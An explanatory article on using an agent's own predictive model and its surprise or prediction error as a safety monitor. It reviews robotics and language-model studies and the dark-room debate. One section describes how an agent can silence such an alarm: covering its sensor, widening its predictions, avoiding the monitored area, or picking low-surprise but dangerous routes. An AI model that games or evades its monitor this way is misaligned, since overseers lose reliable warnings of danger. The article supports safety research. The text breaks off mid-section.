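# When an agent's own predictive model doubles as its safety monitor

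## Background: surprise computed from an agent's own predictions

Some artificial agents carry a predictive model, also called a world model, which predicts what the agent will observe next from what it has observed so far and the action it is about to take. Robots use such models to plan movements, and game-playing programs use them to try out moves before making them. The same model can also serve as a safety monitor. When an observation is far from the prediction, it is reasonable to raise an alarm, stop the agent or hand control to a person. This takes little extra computation because the agent already makes the predictions. But the model learns, and learning can change how often the alarm sounds without changing how much danger the agent is in.

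### The parts of a learning agent

At each step, an agent receives an observation (a camera image, a distance reading, a line of text) and chooses an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In reinforcement learning, designers assign a numerical reward to what happens. For example, a warehouse robot might receive 1 for each parcel it delivers and lose 5 for each collision. Over many attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the policy's numerical parameters so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) summarizes this process as interaction, feedback and refinement. The algorithm reinforces any behavior that earns reward, including behavior the designers did not intend.

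*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes a policy, which maps the agent's information to an action, from a world model, which maps the current state and an action to possible consequences. The world model can learn without any reward. It predicts the next observation, and when that observation arrives, the learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that it would have given such an observation a higher probability. An agent can use the trained model to plan, or practise on sequences of events that the model generates. In some systems the policy and the world model share parameters, so one network produces both actions and predictions.

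### Measuring a failed prediction

"Surprise" has many technical meanings. Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, count 18, some of which measure how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs. The one that suits an alarm is Shannon surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what was then observed:

surprise = −ln p(observation)

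Surprise is measured in nats when it is computed with the natural logarithm. An outcome the model gave a probability of 1/2 has a surprise of 0.69 nats, one it gave 1/100 has 4.6 nats, and one it gave a probability of 1 has zero.

Prediction error is the distance between the predicted and observed outcomes, or the square of that distance. It is simpler because it requires only a single best guess, not a probability for every possibility.

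Suppose the warehouse robot has a sensor that measures the distance to the floor in centimetres. Its model predicts each reading as a Gaussian, the bell-shaped distribution, with a centre μ (the best guess) and a width σ (the scatter that the model expects around it). The surprise of a reading o is then

surprise = ½ ln(2πσ²) + (o − μ)² / (2σ²)

The right-hand term grows with the error, measured in units of the width. The left-hand term penalizes wide predictions, which spread their probability thinly. For a continuous reading, p is a probability density and can exceed 1, so a very narrow and accurate prediction can have negative surprise.

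Suppose the width is 1 centimetre and the monitor raises an alarm when surprise exceeds 4 nats. The robot rolls over a floor panel that has begun to sag, and the reading is 3 centimetres from the prediction. The surprise is 0.92 + 4.5 = 5.42 nats, so the alarm sounds. An error of about 2.5 centimetres would have been enough to trigger it. Readings that follow the predicted Gaussian exceed that error about 13 times in 1,000, and these cause false alarms.

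Modirshanechi and colleagues show that surprise and squared error rank events in the same order when the width of the model's predictive distribution is fixed. If the model can change that width, the two measures can rank events differently, which will matter for the robot.

Model uncertainty is the model's own estimate of how wrong it may be. A common way to obtain it is to train several copies of a network on the same data, each from different random starting values, and to see how far their predictions disagree. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the usual formula, the variance of the M individual predictions μᵢ around their average μ̄:

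model uncertainty = Σ (μᵢ − μ̄)² / (M − 1)

Five copies are typical. If they predict 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2 centimetres, the variance is 0.025. If they predict 7, 9, 10, 12 and 12, it is 4.5. The copies have to agree where training data are plentiful but can differ where data are absent, so more data reduce their disagreement. The width σ describes the noise in the readings themselves, which more data do not reduce. For example, somebody who measures a table repeatedly with a ruler will get slightly different values however many measurements they take.

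A monitor can compute disagreement before the robot moves because the formula contains no observation, but it can compute surprise and prediction error only afterwards. Disagreement is a weaker warning, though, since copies of a model that learned from the same data can share a mistake. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a model on 1,500 trajectories of a simulated car and then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Prediction error rose when the car entered the zone, but disagreement stayed low, and a safety filter that relied on disagreement let the car hit an obstacle.

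### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

All of these formulas measure either how badly an observation fits what the model has learned or the model's own estimate of its error. None contains a term for harm. Fresh paint on the warehouse floor may set off the robot's alarm, while a forklift that passes too close every morning will stop triggering it after enough repetitions.

A video model's prediction error can be a poor guide to whether an event is physically possible. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, rendered a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In each setting, the sphere either stopped at platform height or fell through, giving one possible and one impossible outcome. V-JEPA2, a model that predicts the later part of a video in an internal code instead of in pixels, had a higher average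 error when the sphere stopped than when it fell through, even with the solid platform, where it should stop. A single alarm threshold, fitted on separate scenes, flagged about 69% of the physically possible clips, including every one in which the sphere landed on the platform. In other videos, changing the hue throughout the clip lowered the error, although the physics was the same. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) reports a similar reversal on a pair of videos from another test set. Three models had a larger error for the possible event, perhaps because only that video contained a moving object.

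Those studies concern impossible events rather than harmful ones, and most of them use one kind of model. Still, a surprise signal that flags a resting ball as a violation of physics is some way from detecting danger.

A network can have low uncertainty about an unfamiliar input. If it has learned only to tell cats from dogs, it may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them when the aeroplane shares the features that separate the two. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the network's uncertainty is about which known label to assign, not whether the input is of a new kind. They found that ensembles did not remove the problem.

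### Four ways for the alarm to go quiet

Some weeks later, the robot in the sagging panel example makes the same trip, and the alarm no longer sounds. Any of the following changes would explain this.

| What changed | Prediction error (cm) | Predicted width (cm) | Surprise (nats) | Robot still crosses the panel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original alarm) | 3 | 1 | 5.42 | Yes |
| The robot takes another route | 0.5 | 1 | 1.04 | No |
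| The model learns how far the panel sags | 0.5 | 1 | 1.04 | Yes |
| The model widens its prediction | 3 | 3 | 2.52 | Yes |
| Something covers the sensor, and the reading stays constant | 0 | 1 | 0.92 | Yes |

If the robot takes another route, its surprise falls because it avoids whatever was surprising. The designers would want it to avoid a sagging panel, but a detour around fresh paint would be unnecessary.

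When the model learns how far the panel sags, the alarm stops through honest learning, because the model now predicts the sag better and it is no longer unexpected. The panel may still give way. A policy that uses the better prediction might slow down or keep off the panel, but the alarm no longer contributes to that. Avoiding and honest learning both give 1.04 nats here, so a log of surprise values can't be used to distinguish a robot that keeps off the panel from one that crosses it every day.

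Widening the prediction suppresses the alarm through the model. The best guess is as wrong as before, and a monitor based on prediction error alone would still react. At a width of 3, however, surprise reaches 4 nats only when the error is about 6 centimetres. Ordinary training can widen the prediction without any help from the reward. For an error of 3, the surprise formula has its minimum at a width of 3, and Valdenegro-Toro notes more generally that a model that cannot predict correctly can still lower its training loss by increasing the variance. The wider prediction also slows correction of the best guess, because training pulls the guess towards the reading with a force equal to the error divided by the squared width, which drops from 3 to one third. A width of 3 would be correct if the panel bounced and the readings really scattered by 3 centimetres around the best guess. Here the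 reading is off by the same amount each time, and the model treats this steady offset as noise.

Covering the sensor suppresses surprise by changing the inputs. The model predicts its readings accurately, but they no longer depend on the floor. Surprise drops to 0.92, the lowest possible value at a width of 1, and falls further if the model then narrows its width. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a well-known example by Amodei and colleagues from 2016, in which a cleaning robot earns reward for seeing no mess and so closes its cameras. Theorists' extreme version is the delusion box, a hypothetical device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. In practice, blocking an input does not always lower surprise. When Hristov and colleagues replaced video clips with a single repeated frame, the average error of a V-JEPA2 model went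 up. The covered sensor gives 0.92 only because the robot's model predicts the constant reading.

Gaming is a broader term. It means producing output that scores well while what the score was meant to measure gets worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines reward hacking in nearly the same way, as optimization that favours outputs with a high proxy reward while degrading the true objective. Covering the sensor counts as gaming if developers treat low surprise as a sign of safety, but gaming can also happen without tampering. Suppose developers rank routes by average surprise and the robot takes the one with the lowest. A bumpy corridor with prediction errors of 1.5 scores 2.04 nats, and a smooth ledge beside a loading pit, with errors of 0.2, scores 0.94. The robot takes the ledge, even though the sensor works and the model's predictions have not been manipulated.

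Detecting this requires measuring safety separately. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats it as a warning sign when a proxy score rises from one training step to the next while independently assessed performance falls. This sign can miss exploits that are present from the start or that raise the score without changing performance.

### How optimization pressure reaches the signal

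Whether the robot drifts towards any of these outcomes depends on optimization pressure, meaning any process that favours behaviour with a lower alarm signal. The most direct way to create this pressure is to make the signal part of the reward. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) did this deliberately. They rewarded each agent with the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each new state, which is surprise with the sign reversed. The model learned from the states the agent visited, so the agent could gain both by reaching states that were already likely and by reaching states that would make later ones more likely. Their example is a robot that goes through some unfamiliar states while building a shelter, and then has predictable conditions out of the weather. An obvious objection to such a reward, known as the dark-room problem, is that the agent should simply find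 a dark, unchanging room and stay there.

An agent can learn to avoid alarms even when surprise is not part of its reward. Suppose that each alarm halts the warehouse robot for ten minutes while a person inspects the floor. The robot delivers nothing in that time, so a training algorithm that rewards only parcel deliveries will reinforce whatever makes halts rarer, whether that is a safer route or a loose flap of cardboard over the sensor.

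Joint training can also change the surprise signal if the policy and the predictive model share parameters, because an update that raises reward then alters the predictions too. Wang and colleagues warn that shared representations and data create common-mode failure, in which one fault disables several parts at once. In the robot, those parts would be the policy and the monitor. Separate parameters do not isolate the model completely, because the policy still determines where the robot goes and therefore what data the model learns from.

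Developers can also apply pressure by choosing among finished versions. Suppose they train twenty robots, run each for a week and keep the one with the fewest alarms. If that robot raised few alarms because its predictions happened to cover too wide a range of outcomes, the developers have selected for that flaw, even though no training step involved the alarm.

None of this requires the agent to intend anything, or even to represent that it has an alarm. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), a study of learners that can improve their scores by changing their own inputs, describes incentives purely by behaviour. An incentive is hidden as long as the learner behaves as if it were not there, and a change to the learning algorithm or the training regime can reveal it. A robot that has ignored the cardboard flap for months might therefore start using it after an update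 that nobody connected with the alarm.

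## The case for monitoring an agent with its own model, and what such a monitor misses

Whether an agent can learn to quiet its alarm matters only if the alarm works. Researchers have built alarms and safety filters on agents' own predictive models and tested them on robots, drones and simulated cars. None of these agents was rewarded for a quieter signal, so the tests suggest what such a monitor can detect when there is no optimization pressure to quiet it.

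### The argument for reusing the model

Several of these systems use DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a world model and a policy together. The policy practices mostly on sequences the world model generates, which takes far fewer resources than practice in the real environment. Developers usually discard the world model once training ends. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, argue for keeping it so that the agent can keep predicting while it works and compare each prediction with what happens.

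DreamerV3's world model compresses each observation into a short internal code and reconstructs the observation from that code. The code is only just large enough for the training data, so the model reconstructs familiar observations well and unfamiliar ones badly. The reconstruction error is therefore a rough measure of distance from the training data. Because the policy learned from the same data, Domberg and Schildbach assume that wherever the model predicts badly, the policy also lacks the training to choose a good action.

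If this is right, the monitor has some practical advantages. Nobody has to list the possible faults in advance or collect examples of robots failing. The same method works for a walking robot and a drone because it needs no knowledge of the task, and it can run at every step. The monitor also has access to the agent's sensor readings and chosen actions, whereas an external monitor has to estimate both. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues, 2026) describes an external monitor of this kind, a camera system built for a robotic crane.

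The weakest assumption is that the world model's prediction error indicates how well the policy will perform. The world model is trained to predict everything in the observation, but the policy needs only what matters for its task. The error can therefore be large when the policy performs well or, more worryingly, small when it fails.

### Stopping when predictions fail

In Domberg and Schildbach's method, the agent encodes its current observation, the policy chooses an action and the world model predicts the next state. The policy then chooses an action for that predicted state, the model predicts again, and so on until the agent has imagined 16 steps. The model converts each imagined state into predicted sensor readings and a predicted reward. Once the 16 real steps have passed, the monitor averages the absolute differences:

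error at time t = (1/16) Σ |predicted reading at t+i − actual reading at t+i|, for i = 1 to 16

A matching formula gives the error in predicted reward. If an error exceeds a threshold, the system can trigger a response such as an emergency stop. The averaging smooths out isolated bad predictions, but it also delays the complete score for a given moment by 16 steps.

To test this, the researchers trained agents normally and then changed the environment. When they raised gravity by 50% for a simulated walking figure, the figure dropped to its knees, and the error rose each time it fell. When they tripled the gear ratio in the elbow of a simulated robot arm, the smoothed error rose from about 0.4 to 1.0, with the largest mismatch in the elbow's rotational velocity. They also hit a real 600-gram quadcopter with a broomstick as it flew between the corners of a one-metre square. The error peaked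 because the model had not predicted the hit, but the policy coped, and the error returned to its earlier level once the drone had rebalanced.

The robot arm shows how hard it can be to choose a threshold. Before the fault, the smoothed error peaked at about 1.5 while the arm was picking up a ball normally, higher than the 1.0 it reached after the fault. A fixed threshold low enough to catch the fault would also have stopped the arm during a normal grasp.

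Domberg and Schildbach proposed the emergency stop but did not run it or measure how often a threshold would miss a fault or raise a false alarm. They also caution that prediction error is not a direct measure of safety. For a car, they suggest giving sideways errors more weight than errors along the direction of travel, since a car cannot directly correct a sideways deviation. This weighting requires some of the task-specific knowledge the method was meant to avoid.

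A follow-up, *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026), sets the threshold at three standard deviations from the running average. An alarm triggers retraining of both the world model and the policy instead of stopping the robot. A simulated four-legged robot with a weakened hind leg walked steadily again after about four minutes on average, although in one run the training never settled and the system stopped it. A model car crashed after being moved from simulation to a real track, then took about eight minutes of further driving to stabilize.

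They then put socks on the car's rear wheels to reduce friction. The car sometimes spun out in corners and its reward fell by about 20%, but the averaged observation error hardly changed. The model had mispredicted the car's angular velocity, and averaging over all the readings hid this. A failing policy with low overall error is the more dangerous violation of the assumption. A separate threshold for each reading might have caught the change, though more thresholds also create more chances for false alarms.

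During retraining, the car's policy settled on driving slightly slower, which kept the car from slipping. As with the sagging floor panel, low prediction error alone would not establish that the spins had stopped, because the error would also be low if the policy kept causing spins and the model had learned to predict them.

### Discarding surprising sensor readings

A prediction can fail because the world has changed or because a sensor has broken. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) treat high surprise as a sign of a bad sensor and let the agent ignore that sensor.

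They measure surprise by how much an observation changes the model's internal estimate of the situation:

surprise = KL(estimate after the observation ‖ estimate before it)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are identical. An agent with several sensors uses it as follows:

1. The algorithm gives the model one sensor's reading at a time, with the others blanked out, and computes the surprise for each.
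2. It ranks the sensors from most to least surprising.
3. Starting from the full set, it blanks out the most surprising sensor, then the next one as well, and so on, computing the surprise each time.
4. It gives the policy whichever internal estimate had the lowest surprise.

With seven sensors, this method needs at most 14 evaluations, instead of the 128 needed to try every combination. In driving tests, it usually performed about as well as the full search. A missing sensor itself raises a normally trained model's surprise, so the researchers also blanked out random sensors during training.

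They tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, and in Safety Gymnasium, a set of navigation tasks with penalties for unsafe behavior. They corrupted the sensors with noise, glare, jitter and delays, but always left at least one intact. They compared the method with an ordinary DreamerV3 agent, one trained on images with added noise, and one trained with missing sensors but unable to choose which to ignore. As more sensors failed in the driving tasks, the ordinary agent's score often fell to around zero or below. The agent that selected sensors by surprise lost much less, although delayed images reduced every agent's score.

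For an agent with a single camera, which cannot switch to another sensor, the researchers measure how badly the model reconstructs the current image without using its memory of earlier ones. If the error is more than five standard deviations above normal, the system tries to remove the noise and checks again. If the image still fails, the agent ignores it and acts on the model's prediction until an acceptable image arrives. A version of this method also worked with Cosmos, a large video-generating model. When the researchers corrupted 75% of the input video, rejecting bad frames raised an average quality score for the generated video from 0.755 to 0.810.

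One of their smaller tests is directly relevant to the claim that a self-monitor needs no examples of failure. They replaced the reconstruction error with either surprise or an image classifier trained on 200,000 images with and without Gaussian noise (random variation in each pixel). The table gives the average and standard deviation of the driving score when 75% of the images were corrupted.

| Corruption | Trained classifier | Surprise |
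|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 572 ± 224 | 242 ± 288 |
| Occlusion | 484 ± 286 | 276 ± 333 |
| Colour fringing | −188 ± 360 | 106 ± 191 |
| Jitter | −466 ± 475 | 72 ± 195 |
| Glare | −578 ± 634 | 100 ± 131 |

The classifier did better on the corruption it was trained to recognize and on occlusion, where something blocks part of the image, but far worse on the other three. Surprise never produced a negative average score, though the standard deviation of its scores exceeded the average every time. This is fairly good evidence that surprise covers a wider range of faults than a detector trained on one of them, but is worse at detecting any fault developers can anticipate.

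The method depends on the surprising sensor being the faulty one. Suppose the warehouse robot had two floor sensors, one covered by cardboard and giving a constant reading, and the other correctly detecting that the panel had sagged. The covered sensor would have the lower surprise, so an algorithm that minimizes surprise would tend to keep it and discard the working one. Zollicoffer and colleagues briefly tested changes in the world itself, using a survival game in which, for example, harmless-looking cows attacked the player. The agent had six representations of the same game, such as a map of dangers, and relying on the least surprising one tended to help. They say these results show some potential, but the game did not include a case where the only accurate sensor was also the most surprising.

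### Growing more cautious as errors grow

A system can respond to a failed prediction by leaving a larger safety margin, rather than stopping the robot or discarding the reading. In Cao and Bansal's simulation, a car hit an obstacle when its filter relied on model disagreement. They designed a filter that relies on prediction error instead.

The safety filter uses a learned safety value, which is the smallest margin from failure that the robot would reach from a given state if it acted as safely as possible. A negative value means that failure is already unavoidable. If the value of the predicted next state is above a threshold, the ordinary policy acts. Otherwise, a policy trained only for safety takes over. But the robot learned these values from sequences that its world model generated, so errors in the model can make the values too high.

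To correct for this, the filter measures the distance between the internal state the model predicted and the state the model infers from the actual observation. It records these errors and uses them to set a radius around the next predicted state. It then finds the lowest safety value within that radius and uses it to decide whether the safety policy should take over. As the errors grow, the search includes less safe states and the lowest value moves further below the predicted state's own value, so the safety policy takes over sooner.

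A method called adaptive conformal inference adjusts the radius:

new α = old α + λ × (target − miss)

Here α is the share of errors that the filter allows to fall outside the radius, and "miss" is 1 if the latest error fell outside it and 0 otherwise. Cao and Bansal used a target of 0.2 and a step size λ of 0.05. They also capped the radius to keep the search away from physically meaningless states. The filter starts at this cap, its most cautious setting, because it has almost no recorded errors. Once it has enough, an α of 0.20 gives a radius that covers roughly the smallest 80% of them. One miss then lowers α to 0.16, which raises the coverage to about 84%, while each step without a miss raises α by 0.01.

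With this filter, the simulated car steered away from the obstacle soon after entering the slippery zone. The researchers then compared four filters over 480 runs on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. The runs replayed recorded throws, half of which had originally failed. Under familiar conditions, all four filters rescued many of the failing throws. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, the filter based on disagreement still did well, but a filter with no adaptation and one that adapted to inconsistencies in its own safety values rescued few. When the model received delayed images, the best of the other three filters rescued 50% fewer throws than the one based on prediction error.

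Disagreement had a different problem in a simulated task where a robot arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. After the researchers introduced mismatches between the model and its observations, the disagreement-based filter had the fewest failures, but it triggered so often that the robot frequently stalled. A filter can reach a low failure rate by preventing most of the work, so it is important to count unfinished tasks too.

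Cao and Bansal's mathematical guarantee covers how often prediction errors exceed the radius, not how often the robot fails. It also assumes that the robot's new runs resemble the ones used for calibration, which may not hold once the filter starts intervening. The filter becomes more cautious only after an error has appeared. Training the safety value also requires examples of failure, though measuring prediction error does not. For the tomato task, the researchers trained the safety value on 350 successful and 150 failed demonstrations.

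### A failure signal from imitation learning

In *JEPA Policy*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) obtained a failure signal from a robot trained only on successful demonstrations. Their network learns both to copy an expert's actions and to predict an internal code for the camera images 0.2 seconds later. After the robot has acted, the monitor encodes the actual images and compares the result with the predicted code. The prediction branch adds only 0.29 milliseconds to each decision.

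The test covered 5,200 simulated episodes across eight tasks, and 1,160 of those episodes ended in failure. Each episode's score was the median prediction error over the robot's first five decisions, or about two seconds. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC ranged from 0.554 to 0.754 depending on the task, which means early errors contain some information about whether the robot will eventually fail. The signal also depends on what the network has learned. Predicting that the images would not change gave an average AUROC of 0.508, compared with 0.618 for the trained network.

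When the researchers pooled the scores from all eight tasks, AUROC dropped to 0.501. The usual size of the error differs so much between tasks that an ordinary score in one would be alarming in another, so each task needs its own threshold. Although the signal itself needs no examples of failure, Xu and colleagues note that setting a threshold requires episodes labelled as successes or failures.

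Their results also show a drawback of keeping a monitor separate from the policy. Learning to predict images raised the average success rate over nine tasks from 77.4% to 83.0%, but only when predictions and actions came from shared layers. With separate branches, the average was 76.3%. Developers who split the two to keep one fault from affecting both may therefore lose much of the benefit of a predictive model.

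### Surprise inside language models

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one, so the surprise of each token it receives is easy to compute. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that models also represent this surprise internally and that it affects what they do next. They measured the effect on entropy, the average surprise that the model expects from the next token:

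entropy = −Σ p ln p

Entropy is a sum over all possible tokens, and a low value means that the model is confident about what comes next. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the researchers identified patterns of internal activity that corresponded to different levels of surprise. Pushing the activity towards the high-surprise patterns raised entropy, and pushing it towards the low-surprise patterns lowered it.

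Each of five models trained to act as assistants also had lower entropy on its own answers than on another model's answers to the same prompts. The version of Llama without this training showed no such difference. Asvin G. and Lindsey report that, overall, a model's entropy on its own text is a third to a quarter of its entropy on other text.

The Llama assistant's median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on web pages, which complicates any alarm based on surprise. An alarm set for its own writing would probably go off constantly when it read a web page, and one set for web pages could miss something odd in its own writing. An agent that alternates between writing text and reading files or search results would need a different threshold for each. The researchers used simple prompts and did not test such agents.

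Asking the model whether something is wrong is not a substitute for reading its surprise signal. Llama could often report correctly that somebody else had written the start of its answer. Replacing some of the model's stored activity from the user's prompt reversed these reports. The part of this change that lay along the entropy and surprise patterns did not alter the reports on its own, but the rest of the change was enough to reverse them. These reports therefore came from a different mechanism than the model's reaction to surprise.

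### Gradual drift, periodic drift and a robot that falls too soon

Most of the changes these researchers made to robots and sensors were abrupt, but a real sensor can also go wrong gradually, as when a camera lens fogs up. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) tested whether prediction error reveals this kind of drift in four simulated robots: the two-legged runner HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged walker Walker2d, and the four-legged Ant. After training a policy for each, Hong trained a separate network to predict the next observation from the current one and the action.

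Each test episode lasted up to 1,000 steps. The first 300 were normal and gave the detectors a baseline. From then on, Hong added an error to the robot's velocity readings, which followed one of two formulas, with t counted from the start of the drift:

linear drift = ε × t

periodic drift = ε × sin(2π × 0.01 × t)

The study tested 16 values of ε, which sets the strength of the drift, from 0.0001 to 0.5, and ran 80 episodes for each combination of settings. It used three families of detectors. The first compared a smoothed average of the squared prediction error with its baseline, the second tested for an increase in the error's variance, and the third checked whether the error exceeded the 95th or 99th percentile of its normal values.

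For linear drift, detection went from almost never to almost always over a narrow range of ε. All three families showed this sharp threshold, but its position depended on the robot and the detector's settings. The ranges below are for the detectors based on a smoothed average. The last column shows each threshold multiplied by 700, which is the size the drift would reach by the end of a full episode.

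| Robot | Model's normal error | Threshold for ε | Drift after 700 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.163 | 0.0003 to 0.004 | 0.21 to 2.8 |
| Hopper | 0.002 | 0.007 to 0.012 | 4.9 to 8.4 |
| Walker2d | 0.095 | 0.0003 to 0.003 | 0.21 to 2.1 |
| Ant | 0.025 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.07 to 0.7 |

A more accurate model did not make drift easier to detect. Hopper's model had the smallest normal error and the highest threshold. Larger networks predicted better, but their thresholds were almost the same. Hong's explanation is that the detector measures errors relative to their normal variation, which also shrinks as the model improves.

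The detectors on Walker2d raised alarms in 12% to 44% of episodes with almost no drift. At a drift strength chosen for comparison, they did little better than chance at telling drifting episodes from normal ones. CUSUM, a classical method that adds up small deviations over time, raised false alarms in more than 95% of drift-free episodes.

The threshold depends partly on the length of the test. Linear drift keeps growing, so a slow drift that goes undetected for 700 steps might trigger the same detector after 7,000, though the robot may have come to harm by then. The experiment therefore does not establish that some rates of drift are too slow ever to be detected.

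Hong also reports that no detector picked up periodic drift at any strength, and concludes that such drift is fundamentally invisible to this kind of monitor. The comparison does not support such a strong claim because the two kinds of drift differ greatly in size. By the end of an episode, linear drift has grown to 700 times ε, while periodic drift never exceeds ε. In one analysis of HalfCheetah, with ε at 0.01, a measure of error-signal strength was about 202 times its baseline under linear drift and 0.8 times under periodic drift, but the linear drift could reach 7 while the periodic drift could not exceed 0.01.

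The paper's explanation is that positive and negative deviations cancel over each cycle. They cancel in a simple average, but not once the monitor squares its errors. If periodic drift passed fully into the prediction error, it would add ε²/2 to the squared error on average, or 0.125 at the highest strength of 0.5. Even averaged over all 11 of Hopper's readings, that is more than four times the model's normal error. A detector should have flagged an increase that large, so size alone may not explain the result either.

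Another possible explanation is that the drift barely affects the prediction error. The network predicts the next reading from the current one, so if both contain nearly the same offset, the prediction can still be close. These detectors missed periodic drifts with strengths of up to 0.5 that repeated every 100 steps. Even at 0.5, such a drift changes by at most 0.03 from one step to the next, which adds only about 0.001 when squared. Linear drift also changes slowly, but it eventually carries the readings far outside the training data, where the network's predictions fail. The study did not test this explanation. Testing it would require comparing linear and periodic drifts that reach the same size, and varying how fast the periodic drift oscillates.

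Hopper sometimes fell before any detector raised an alarm. When ε was 0.05, it fell on average 25 steps after the drift began, but the detectors needed about 50 steps of data from after the start of the drift. Stronger drift could trigger an alarm in time, and weaker drift could leave the robot standing long enough for detection, so the gap occurred at intermediate strengths. Hopper fell in about half of episodes even with almost no drift, so this does not show that every robot has such a gap. HalfCheetah and Ant had no such gap, and Walker2d had a milder version.

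A monitor's value for safety depends on how much time its alarm leaves before the accident. Wang and colleagues recommend measuring the delay from when the hazard begins, as judged from outside the system, to the first alert that someone or something can act on. They count detection without a timely response as evidence of diagnosis, not of protection. By that standard, an alarm that sounds 50 steps into the drift does not protect Hopper, however reliable it is.

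None of the policies in these studies learned to avoid triggering a monitor. Hong trained each policy before training the network that monitored it, and the other robots and simulated cars earned no reward for low surprise. The monitors therefore missed faults and raised late alarms without any policy gaming them. One of Domberg and Schildbach's suggestions could encourage gaming. Where nobody knows which prediction errors matter, they propose feeding the errors back to the agent and training it to react to them. The agent might learn to slow down when its predictions fail, but depending on the reward, it might also learn which actions keep the errors small.

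## The dark-room problem in theories of the predictive brain

According to an influential group of theories about the brain, people and other animals act to lower their own surprise, unlike the monitored agents in the previous section. Critics object that such a creature should retreat to a dark room, where little would surprise it. The debate over this dark-room problem centers on what a creature expects, which also determines what a surprise alarm can detect.

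### Changing the prediction or changing the world

Predictive processing is a group of theories in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce the error. *The Problems with Prediction* (Sims, 2017) describes a model with many levels. Each level predicts the activity of the one below and receives back only the part it failed to predict. Higher levels hold more general knowledge, which helps settle ambiguous input. For example, clanging behind a door marked "kitchen" will probably sound like pots and pans.

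The brain can reduce a prediction error by changing the prediction to fit the world, as in perception, or by changing the world to fit the prediction, as in action. To lift an arm, the brain predicts the sensations of an arm that is already up, and reflexes move the arm until those sensations arrive. This works only if the brain keeps the false prediction while the arm is still down. Theorists explain how it does this in terms of precision, the weight the brain gives a signal according to its estimated reliability. A prediction with high precision resists correction and leads to movement, while one with low precision is revised to fit the evidence.

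The free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, applies this idea to every living thing. An organism survives only while it stays within a narrow range of states, so it has to keep its average surprise low. Surprise is again −ln p(observation). An organism usually cannot calculate it, because it would have to add up the probability of the observation under every possible cause. It can calculate free energy instead:

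free energy = surprise + KL(belief about the causes ‖ ideal belief given the observation)

The ideal belief is the one that exact probability theory would give under the organism's own model. KL divergence is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) derive this upper bound in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* and note that the bound becomes a better estimate of surprise as free energy falls.

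Suppose a rabbit hears a rustle. Its model gives a 10% chance that a fox is nearby and a 90% chance that there is only wind. A fox would cause a rustle with probability 0.8 and the wind with probability 0.2, so the overall probability of a rustle is 0.26 and the rustle's surprise is 1.35 nats. If the rabbit does not change its belief, its free energy is 1.47 nats. If it raises the probability of a fox to 31%, the ideal value, its free energy falls to 1.35 nats. Perception cannot lower it further. To experience less surprise in future, the rabbit has to go somewhere else or learn a better model.

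### The argument for staying in the dark

Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, traces the dark-room idea to a 1992 remark by David Mumford, who compared perfect prediction of the world to Nirvana and thought that the cortex was striving for it. Mumford did not mean this as an objection. As an objection, it runs as follows:

1. An animal acts only to minimize its surprise.
2. Nothing surprising happens in a dark, silent, unchanging room, so an animal has less surprise there than anywhere else.
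3. An animal that can reach such a room will therefore go there and stay.
4. Animals do not do this, and one that did would starve.
5. So animals do not act only to minimize surprise.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 are premises, and the others follow from them. Sims finds several worries behind the argument. The "negative problem" is that minimizing surprise seems to mean minimizing stimulation. The "positive problem" is that a creature with a reason to leave the room may still have no reason to play, explore or take advantage of good luck. Gershman and Daw, whom Sims quotes, ask whether someone who has always been poor should refuse a winning lottery ticket because wealth would be unfamiliar. Clark (2017), in *A nice surprise?*, raises a similar puzzle about people who deliberately seek surprising events. The "triviality problem" is that the theory may become compatible with any behavior if defenders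 explain each awkward case by adding another expectation.

The simplest reply is to give up premise 1 and say that some brain processes seek reward without using a predictive model. Sims thinks few defenders will want this, because much of the theory's appeal is that it explains perception and action with one mechanism. Some defenders say the predictive model determines when reward-seeking takes over. But then surprise minimization controls behavior again, so the objection still applies.

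### Surprise depends on what a creature expects

Friston rejects premise 2. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss this reply in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem*, a conversation in which Friston speaks as a physicist, Thornton as an information theorist and Clark as a philosopher. Friston distinguishes two quantities:

H(s) = how unpredictable the sensory signals are in themselves

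H(s | m) = how surprising those signals are, on average, to a creature with model m

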